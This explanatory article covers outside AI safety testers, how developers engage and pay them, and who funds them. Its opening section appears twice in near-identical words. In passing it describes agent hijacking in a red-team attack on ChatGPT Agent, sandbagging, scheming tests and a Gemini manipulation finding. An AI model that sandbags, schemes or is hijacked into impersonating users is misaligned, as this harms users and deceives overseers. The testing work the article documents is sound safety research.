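# Outside safety testers of AI companies: their consulting relationships and their funding

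## What outside testers do for AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before releasing them. Their own staff do most of this work, but the companies bring in small nonprofits, security firms, university researchers and government institutes for part of it. An outside team may spend a week or two trying to get an unreleased chatbot to help with a cyberattack, measuring how long a programming job the model can finish unaided, or looking for flaws in the company's own risk analysis. When the company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a document that reports its safety tests and often includes a paragraph on the outside testers' findings.

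A *developer* is a company that builds AI models, and a *frontier developer* is one whose models are among the most capable. A *tester* is any outside firm or nonprofit that attacks, measures or reviews a developer's models or practices. Their relationship rests mostly on private agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says developers take part voluntarily and hold most of the bargaining power over terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for independent external evaluations, but signing is optional. Several American developers have also promised in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites that accord as one reason for the company's own programme.

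The developer picks the tester, decides what the tester may see, often offers to pay, and usually reads the results before anyone else. People in the field disagree about how much this matters and whether a tester who cares about safety should accept such terms.

### Red teaming, evaluation, audit and advice

People use these words loosely, sometimes for the same work. We can distinguish them more clearly by asking whether the developer will use the result to fix a fault or the public will use it to judge the developer.

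*Red teaming* means trying, with permission, to make a system fail or cause harm so that its owner can fix the weakness. The developer is the main user of the findings, so the work can be useful even if no one else reads them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes an example. In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two security holes that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

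An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. METR, a nonprofit, estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, has a test of practical virology knowledge. Developers use results like these to decide whether a model is ready for release, and outsiders use them to assess whether the developer decided well. Outsiders should be careful not to read too much into a good score. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute said that the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe, and that an evaluation offered a snapshot.

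An *audit* checks a developer's claims or practices against a standard, using information that the public does not have. It mainly serves people outside the company. Brundage and colleagues include users, investors, insurers and policymakers, who need a verdict they can rely on without seeing the confidential information behind it. They say very little current work fits this description. Most of it measures models rather than confirming specific claims, partly because developers have seldom made claims specific enough to confirm.

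Outside testers also give developers *consulting advice* on how to do their own work better. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one case. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. It tested this itself, since few outsiders have the equipment, and asked outside reviewers to criticise the method over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it did not adopt the others.

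That was advice, by the definition above. OpenAI also presents it, reasonably enough, as external assessment that should raise confidence in the company. Companies often use testers' work in both ways, and I think most of the disagreement about testers comes from this.

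## What outside testers do for AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release. Their own staff do most of this work, but they bring in outsiders for part of it, such as small nonprofits, security firms, university researchers and government institutes. An outside team may spend a week or two trying to get an unreleased chatbot to help with a cyberattack, measuring how long a programming job the model can finish unaided, or checking the company's own risk analysis for flaws. When the company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which reports its safety tests and often includes a paragraph on the outsiders' findings.

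A *developer* is a company that builds AI models, and a *frontier developer* is one whose models are among the most capable. A *tester* is any outside firm or nonprofit that attacks, measures or reviews a developer's models or practices. Developers and testers work together mostly by private agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as taking part voluntarily and holding substantial power over the terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluations from signatories, but signing is optional. Developers have also promised in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions this accord alongside the company's own commitments.

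The developer picks the tester, decides what the tester may see, often offers to pay, and usually reads the results before the public does. People who work in the field disagree about how much this matters and whether a tester who cares about safety should accept such terms.

### Red teaming, evaluation, audit and advice

People use these terms loosely, sometimes applying more than one to the same work. It is easier to tell them apart by asking whether the developer will use the result to fix a fault or the public will use it to judge the developer.

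*Red teaming* means trying, with permission, to make a system fail or cause harm so that its owner can fix the weakness. The developer is the main user of the results, and the work can be useful even if nobody else reads them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes an example. In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, worked with OpenAI to attack ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two security holes that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites.

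An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. METR, a nonprofit, estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, has a test of virology skills. Developers use results like these to decide whether a model is ready for release, and outsiders use them to judge whether the developer decided well. Outsiders should be careful how much they read into a good score, though. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, said the science was too young for an evaluation to certify that a model was safe, and described evaluations as offering a snapshot.

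An *audit* checks a developer's claims or practices against a standard, with access to information that the public does not have. Brundage and colleagues intend audits mainly for users, investors, insurers and policymakers, who need a verdict they can rely on without seeing the confidential information themselves. They say very little current work meets this description. Most of it measures models without confirming the developer's specific claims, partly because developers have seldom made claims specific enough to confirm.

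Testers also give *consulting advice*, which helps developers do their own work better. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one case. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could train it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. It ran the experiment itself, since few outsiders have the infrastructure, and asked outside reviewers to criticise the method over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it did not adopt the others.

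That was advice, by the definition above. OpenAI also reasonably presents it as external assessment that should raise confidence in the company. Testers' work is often used in both ways, which causes much of the disagreement about them. A friendly paid specialist who knows the developer's engineers may be the ideal choice for helping a developer fix problems, but the work can reassure readers only if they believe the tester would have reported bad news just as readily.

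Developers' own terms do little to distinguish consulting from checking developers' claims. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts outside work into three functions. These are confirmation (checking whether the developer ran its tests soundly and drew fair conclusions), robustness (testing the same safety claims with the tester's own methods) and supplementation (providing the developer with expertise or extra staff). Supplementation is consulting, and the Forum describes it as less about judging safety claims than about building tests for internal use. But the Forum calls all three "third-party assessment", so a reader can't tell from that term alone whether anyone checked the developer's claims.

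Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, draws another distinction that applies to all of this work, between fact generation and evidence analysis, in notes posted to the forum LessWrong. In fact generation, the tester finds out something new, for instance how often a model completes a hacking exercise. In evidence analysis, the tester works out what existing facts, many of them supplied by the developer, imply about risk. Buck classes the dangerous-capability tests of METR and the UK institute as fact generation, along with Apollo Research's tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models is classed as evidence analysis.

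Buck suspects that the two jobs need quite different skills and doubts that one organisation gains much by doing both. He finds it odd that widely cited papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat them as one. He also guesses that once the risks are serious, outsiders will generate only a small share of the facts that matter, and the company will report the rest. If he is right, the most important outside work will be reading evidence that the developer chose to share, and a tester's ability to notice what is missing will matter more than its skill at running experiments.

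### Who the testers are

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, most of them in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. They estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20, while the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. These are rough estimates from January 2026, based on public information, but several of Brundage's coauthors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they are well placed to make them.

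For the question of independence, the useful way to sort testers is by legal form and by where their money comes from.

Some nonprofits turn down payment from the developers they test. METR, the best known, takes no fees for its evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment for a six-week assessment inside OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The announcement covers only that assessment, not Transluce's general policy on payment.

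Other nonprofits accept fees, but it is hard to find out which ones. OpenAI says it offers compensation to every outside assessor and that some decline, which implies that others accept, but it does not name them. Brundage and colleagues write that philanthropy and company payments together fund the field, without giving a breakdown. SecureBio, a nonprofit whose virology test OpenAI used on GPT-5, is plausibly in this group, but the public record of that work does not show whether OpenAI paid it. Apollo Research is even harder to classify. Brundage and colleagues counted it among the nonprofits in January 2026, but by that November the website carrying Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) was also advertising Watcher, a monitoring product.

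The for-profit specialists sell expertise, as security companies have long done. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI referred to it by its earlier name, Pattern Labs, in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Goodfire does interpretability research, studying a model's internal workings instead of only its answers. Its current work at OpenAI is close to consulting. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the work's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it finds. Accenture, a large consulting company, now works as an evaluator for Anthropic.

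Governments run the remaining testers. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a think-tank paper that Google supported. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has concentrated on national security since 2025. Both are publicly funded, so they don't need fees from developers, but they still need developers' consent because they get unreleased models through voluntary agreements.

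### One engagement from start to finish

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it described the outside tests of the model and published excerpts from its contracts with testers. The excerpts are illustrative, so the terms for any one tester may have differed.

The work begins with deciding what to test. For GPT-5, OpenAI wanted outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming and deception, laboratory planning in biology, and offensive hacking. OpenAI says the outside team uses its own methods within an area like these and reaches its own claim about the model. In separate guidance on evaluations, OpenAI says the most useful reports state which claim the test set-up is meant to examine. That is good practice, and it also shows how much the choice of scope determines what a report covers. A tester asked to measure hacking skill, for example, will not assess how the company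 handles warnings from its staff.

OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements. In excerpts from these agreements, the tester is called the "Supplier", and confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. The confidentiality of the terms helps explain why outsiders know so little about these deals. Brundage and colleagues found that developers and testers across the field almost always negotiate one to one, in private, and that regulators and the public rarely see what they agreed about scope, access or publication. Testers have started to push for common terms through their own body, the AI Evaluator Forum, which dates from December 2025 and has issued a first standard on minimum operating conditions.

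The developer then gives the testers some level of access to the model. With black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning. White-box access covers the full internals, including the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Those working on biology and cybersecurity also got versions with safeguards removed, so they could see what the model could do when it didn't refuse. Several organisations could read the model's reasoning directly, which helps to catch *sandbagging*, where a model underperforms on purpose because it has noticed that it is being tested.

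Brundage and colleagues write that testers rarely if ever receive reasoning traces, training data or model internals. They acknowledge pilot projects that shared reasoning, but describe them as short and narrow, sometimes limited to a fixed set of examples. The Frontier Model Forum favors restricting access as a matter of principle. It says testers should get "only the minimum information necessary", under confidentiality agreements, with protection for training data and weights.

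Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months. The AI Security Institute, writing before it changed its name in February 2025, planned around similar limits. Its lightest tier of automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a write-up. A standard round with some manual work took one to two weeks. The heaviest tier, with full expert red teaming and perhaps a study of how much the model helps human volunteers, took several weeks and was reserved for models that had produced worrying results in lighter tiers.

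Outside testers can lose much of a short testing period to technical problems. Brundage and colleagues list software faults that appear only hours into a run, tight caps on how many questions a tester may send, and developers who update the model halfway through, which invalidates the results so far. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently, outsiders often tested the final version shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for some time. Since the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let a few testers work inside the company for weeks or months.

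At the end of the window, the tester reports privately to the developer. A finding can do the most direct good at this stage. Brundage and colleagues credit pre-release tests by the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before launch. The seniority of the people who receive the report depends on the agreement. In the current pilot, Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, bypassing the people whose work it is reviewing.

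OpenAI says "we review and approve publications from third-party assessments", citing confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts allow non-commercial research publication only with OpenAI's prior written approval. One excerpt is looser, exempting research results from publicly available versions of the model and lifting confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets. Even under that excerpt, a tester who found something alarming in an early version that OpenAI retrained before launch would still need permission to disclose it before the two years were up.

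METR and Irregular both published reports on GPT-5 after this review, and Apollo Research had earlier done the same for OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI has therefore approved substantial reports, but these three cases don't show how often it has refused or trimmed one, because a blocked report leaves no public trace. The Frontier Model Forum offers no rule on who should approve publication, and says its members and others have yet to develop protocols for sharing findings.

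The last step is the system card, which the developer writes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports testers' findings there "where possible and relevant". Most readers will see no other account of the engagement. Brundage and colleagues find that system cards often refer to outside testers only in general terms and give few details of method. Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessment without naming who did it, so readers don't know whom to ask about the work.

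### What a tester can receive

A tester gets four kinds of thing from a developer, and only one of them is a fee.

1. **Fees.** OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as direct payment, subsidised model use or both, and says payment never depends on the results. Where the company under assessment both chooses and pays its assessor, the arrangement is *auditee-pays*. The Frontier Model Forum takes no position on it, leaving "sustainable funding models" for future work.
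2. **Free model use.** Large test suites mean running a model many thousands of times, and testers have a fraction of a developer's computing budget. Credits or free computing time can decide whether a small nonprofit runs a test at all.
3. **Early access.** This covers unreleased models, reasoning traces, internal documents and conversations with staff. No one but the developer can supply it. It is valuable in its own right, too: Brundage and colleagues note that testers choose engagements partly for what they expect to learn, such as a chance to try a new kind of access.
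4. **Reputation.** A mention in a system card or a joint paper with a well-known developer tells other developers, donors and job applicants that the tester is worth taking seriously.

A tester can accept some kinds of support from an AI company and refuse others. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally, a standard that covers much more than fees. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce's staff will also work with at least one model that the public cannot use.

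## Who pays the testers, and how much of it is visible

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 meeting of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outside organisations, or a little over two per system card.

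The study finds that the same outside testers work with multiple developers, and that some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. It also finds that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources pays for much of this work, and that the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. But that would be true even in a field with plenty of independent money, because foundations specialise. One that worries about AI risk will fund several testers, while one that works on malaria will fund none. The overlap between developers and funders matters more for the testers' independence than the concentration of funding does.

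The mapping relies, by the study's own account, on what testers and funders disclose, and it starts from what developers chose to put in their system cards. If a developer leaves an engagement out, or credits an unnamed third party as Google DeepMind often does, the mapping can't trace the tester. The 68% is the internal share of evaluations, not of effort or money, so an automated benchmark that runs overnight counts as much as three weeks of expert red teaming. Some tests could reasonably count as internal or external, because an outsider wrote them and the developer ran them.

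Foundations often publish the exact amounts of their grants, while developers and testers mostly keep fees private. Estimates based on public sources therefore probably tend to overstate the share of testers' funding that comes from philanthropy and understate the share that comes from companies.

### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, helped start Apollo Research. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records $1,535,480 for startup costs in June 2023. The grantmaker later added $2,178,700 for general support, which Apollo Research could spend as it chose, including on testing models, studying their internals or advising governments. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the combined $3.7 million paid for testing.

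The same funder has given far more to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Nine of these, totalling about $47.8 million, came from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026. The last was $22,732,096. Again, only part of this money is for testing. One grant of $2,740,000 paid for a public tracker of data centres.

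METR's largest published gift came through the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million in total for Canary, a joint project with the research nonprofit RAND to build tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. RAND's *Canary* mentions further support for related research from RAND's discretionary funds and from "partner collaborations", but does not name the partners.

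A tester that takes no fees from developers has to raise money on this scale elsewhere. METR says it runs on donations. Its named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but it doesn't give the size of each gift. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A ban on company money alone would still let a developer's staff donate, and they can be rich enough to fund a tester by themselves.

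The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose funders include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spreads its money more widely. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted $34.33 million across the 89 organisations that the fund recommended that year and estimated that about $29 million of it went to AI. The post has no separate line for testing, so it counts groups that test models together with other AI organisations.

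Figures for individual testers are less complete. Epoch AI reports $195,000 from the fund in May 2026 and $451,000 that October. For METR, Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists $120,000 in the 2025 round plus $428,000 in matching-pledge money. Longterm Wiki is a third-party database and marks the entry as needing attention, so these figures are provisional. METR confirms that the fund has recommended it for donations but doesn't give the amount.

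Grants arrive unevenly, so a tester's finances are hard to judge from a single year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter, gives an extreme example from tax filings, in which Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year when it spent $2.9 million. The newsletter takes this as a sign of fragility. It may be, but a charity can also receive or record several years of support at once. The newsletter also allows that a grant cycle may simply have ended.

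Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) provides better evidence of strain because it comes from the people raising the money. Apollo Research had kept, on average, enough cash for about nine months of spending. It was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and it said that fundraising had meaningfully reduced the time its leaders spent on technical work and management.

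### Governments and the industry's own fund

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on makers of general-purpose models, buys testing from outside groups. It put out a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported. The lots include €2 million for hacking and €1.8 million each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for loss of control over AI systems, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on LessWrong.

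These sums are modest once the winners divide them. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the first lot, a three-year project led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, with SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors. The announcement gives no contract value. Even if the consortium won the lot's full budget, an even split among the six organisations would give each €100,000 a year, before computing costs.

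Donors sometimes make up the difference. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the tender's lot for harmful manipulation, meaning AI systems that talk people into harmful beliefs or acts. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable money from entrepreneurs, records in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that it gave $500,000 to FAR.AI for the evaluations it was developing for that consortium, and $200,000 to Apart Research, which was running manipulation tests for the same office. Founders Pledge says the nonprofits needed funding before the office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. A government contract may therefore show who commissioned a test but not who covered its full cost.

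The same report gives an example of what this funding can achieve. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when someone asked for the same material directly. According to Founders Pledge, after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge is a funder explaining its choice of grantee, so it has some interest in presenting the work as a success.

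Other testers have government income too. SecureBio (2026) calls the European work its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American institute CAISI. METR says a small part of its income comes from a contract with the AI Office on loss-of-control risks. It also lists among its funders the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own testing staff.

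The AI Safety Fund mixes company and charitable money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic backers including Tallinn and the Packard Foundation, and it had over $10 million in total. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, an average of roughly half a million dollars each. They include SecureBio, FAR.AI and Apollo Research, which got a grant to build monitors that detect scheming in AI agents.

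A pooled fund separates the developer from the tester to some extent, because no single company provides the money. The separation was greater at first, when the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, took over. The Forum's announcement doesn't divide the fund's total between companies and charities, so it is impossible to tell how much of Apollo Research's grant came from the developers whose models it tests. The grants differ from fees because they pay for specified research projects, not assessments of particular releases.

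### Whether testing's share has grown

To show that testing takes a growing share of AI safety funding, we would need to know how much was spent each year on testing and on AI safety as a whole. We can't get these figures from the published grants, because general-support grants cover testing and other work together, and the breakdown of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round has no category narrower than "AI". Government contracts and company fees aren't donations, so even a complete record of donations would miss part of any change.

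Some testers have more money than they did. Going by the dates on Epoch AI's list, Coefficient Giving's grants to it totaled about $2 million in 2022, $7.1 million in 2023, $4.1 million in 2024, $8.6 million in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026. Most of the 2026 increase comes from the October grant, and Epoch AI doesn't say how many years that grant has to last. We also can't tell from these totals whether testers' share of safety spending has grown, because spending on other kinds of safety work may have risen just as fast.

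It is unclear whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total is rising or falling. In its announcement for 2026, reposted by the grants directory Granted AI, the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million across all rounds, and the 2025 figure is well within that range.

Funders have at least asked for more testing work. In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy argued that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected, and that outside testers faced serious limits on access. The call shows what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, but finding out what it paid would require a list of the resulting grants.

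### Developers' fees and investors' money

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) states that frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluations. The claim about choosing is mostly right, but the claim about paying needs exceptions for METR, Transluce's OpenAI pilot and the government institutes. For the rest of the field, the public can sometimes learn that a developer paid a tester, but almost never how much.

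OpenAI discloses more than most companies but doesn't say how much it pays testers. In July 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid private consultants "in some instances", but didn't name them. A tester that signed the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's sample contracts would presumably need the company's permission to publish its fee.

Two other developers told the Future of Life Institute even less about money. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it intended to share its model with independent organisations for evaluation but preferred not to name them. xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities before release, so it had no fees to report.

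Apollo Research says that in 2024 it had income from commercial contracts with clients such as governments and frontier AI companies, as well as donations. The nonprofit was therefore already earning money from frontier developers while foundations were supporting it. In the same update, it names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as partners, but it doesn't say which of them paid or how its income was split between contracts and donations.

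Epoch AI goes further and publishes a list of clients. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, developed FrontierMath for OpenAI, and did a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. It says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners, and that it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. The page lists a foundation's gift as $22,732,096 but gives no figure for any of these engagements, and it may omit those worth less than $30,000. We can therefore compare Epoch AI's donors with each other but can't tell what fraction of its income comes from the companies whose models it measures.

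Epoch AI also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. Such investments give a tester a financial stake in the industry that a list of its grants and clients would not show.

Free model use is even harder to value. METR describes the tokens it gets from developers as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens are the small chunks of text that developers count to measure use of a model. A developer could easily state what METR's tokens would have cost a paying customer. Until one does, the accounts of a tester that accepts no money from the companies it tests will omit a contribution from them that may be large.

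Most of the fees that would matter for judging independence are therefore undisclosed:

- what OpenAI pays each assessor, and which ones accept payment
- how much Apollo Research earned from frontier developers, and from which ones
- what Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic paid Epoch AI
- the cash value of the free model use that METR and others receive

Irregular's and Accenture's fees have not surfaced publicly either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says the testers' proposed minimum conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal, where a tester stands aside because of a conflict of interest. Those conditions could govern how a developer pays without revealing the amount.

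Venture capital pays for some of the for-profit testers, and Apollo Research has since raised a seed round and changed its legal form. Unlike a grant-maker, an investor owns part of the company and expects it to grow, which usually means finding more customers. The amount a tester has raised is also a poor guide to how much it depends on developers. The relevant figure is the share of its revenue that comes from them, but a company can announce its funding and keep its customers and revenue private.

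### What evaluation reports say about the tester

Readers might expect evaluation reports to disclose some of this. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) checked 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside testers. It gave each report 0 for saying nothing about a topic, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one. The scores measured only disclosure, not the quality of the testing. For example, a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

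| What the report should explain | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 |

"Integrity" here means how the tester was selected and who paid it. Only three of the 20 reports had any information on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even these mostly described arrangements for the people who supplied human comparison scores. All three came from developers, two from Google and one from Cohere. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes all scored zero on integrity.

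A zero means that the report didn't cover the matter, and it is no evidence of a hidden conflict. A reader would have had to look elsewhere, though METR's funding policy is on its website today and the government institutes are public bodies. Many of the 20 are general papers introducing a new model, where a page on auditors' contracts would be unusual. With a three-point scale and a small sample, the differences between individual reports don't mean much.

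But the gap between topics is too large for coarse scoring to explain. Twelve reports described the testers' expertise, but only three gave their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations. Seven specified the testers' resources, including their level of access to the model. Leaving out those resources can mislead a reader about the result, since a tester who failed to make a model misbehave in three days with the safeguards on has shown much less than one who failed in a month with them off.

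Disclosure may have improved since February 2025, the date of the study's last report. OpenAI published its contract excerpts nine months later, and METR now promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it could not remove. At the time of the study, there was little outside pressure to disclose. Staufer and colleagues read 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and companies' own safety policies, and found that only eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and two for disclosure about access. The eight included the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not those of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI.

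The study's own funding shows how small the field is. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, paid stipends to two of its authors, and Open Philanthropy has given MATS $660,000 for research projects. Staufer and colleagues disclose the stipends in their acknowledgements, but most of the reports they scored did not disclose as much. Several of the ten people they interviewed, who work on evaluations or evaluation policy, said the field still judges testers informally, by reputation and impressions of their past work.

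## The case for taking no money from the companies assessed

When a tester reports that an unreleased model is too weak to be dangerous, almost nobody outside the developer can repeat the work, so everyone else has to decide whether to believe the tester. METR tries to make its reports easier to believe by refusing money from the companies it assesses, and it has explained this position more fully than any other tester.

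METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that she left partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She also said that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective from outside.

### Why a fee can do harm even if the work is sound

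METR's main product is a judgement that other people can rely on. Its president, Chris Painter, describes METR as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR hopes to give early warning if developers are on track to lose control of their systems, and a warning is useful only if governments and companies believe it. Wall Street investors already study METR's time-horizon chart for signs that AI progress is slowing, and developers compete for higher scores on it, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

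A fee gives these readers a second explanation for a favourable finding, which is that the tester may want to keep a client. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that the tester always clears a safe model. If the reader believes the tester would also clear a dangerous model 10% of the time, through honest mistakes, then a clean report lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 9% (0.05/0.55). If the reader then learns that the developer paid, and suspects that the tester would clear a dangerous model 30% of the time, the same report lowers the probability only to about 23% (0.15/0.65).

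A report is worth less to the reader if the company paid the tester a fee, even if the tester would have run the same tests with the same care without one. The argument for refusing fees therefore depends on readers having a reasonable suspicion that they can't easily dispel, and doesn't require evidence that fees have biased anyone. If testers routinely published their data, contracts and methods, readers could check for bias themselves and a fee would matter less.

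Taking a developer's money also mainly damages the credibility of reassuring reports. A paid tester that reports something alarming has gone against its own financial interest, so readers have no reason to discount the finding because of the fee, and may even trust it more. The reassuring reports are the ones a developer most wants to cite, so a developer that wants the public to believe its model is safe has its own reason to prefer a tester it can't pay.

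Testers can also take fees and try to control the resulting conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists the company's rules: it refuses payment that depends on the outcome, recuses any employee with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, and generally asks clients to pay fair market value. These rules may work well, but outsiders can't see how Apollo Research applies them. Readers also have to trust METR's claim that it takes no money from the companies it assesses, but that claim is simpler, and a single invoice would disprove it.

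METR also defends its position by saying that independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research directions. A tester that depends on contracts has to spend much of its time on questions that clients will pay to answer. METR's *Why donate?* lists a randomised trial which found that experienced open-source programmers overestimate how much AI tools help their productivity. A company that sells such tools seems unlikely to commission that study. But a tester could use profits from contracts to fund its own research, so this argument is weaker than the one about trust.

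### METR's rules and how they tightened

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. For risk assessment, it states a firmer rule in *Featured Research*: it "does not accept compensation for this work". The rule covers its capability evaluations of frontier models, its independent reviews of developers' own risk assessments, and the Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission inside those companies.

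METR also has a published conflict-of-interest policy, in which it calls accurate and impartial assessments of companies its "highest priority". It commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any remaining ones in the assessment itself. Such disclosure would fill the gap that Staufer and colleagues found in earlier outside reports, but METR would still decide what counts as a conflict and whether it has dealt with it.

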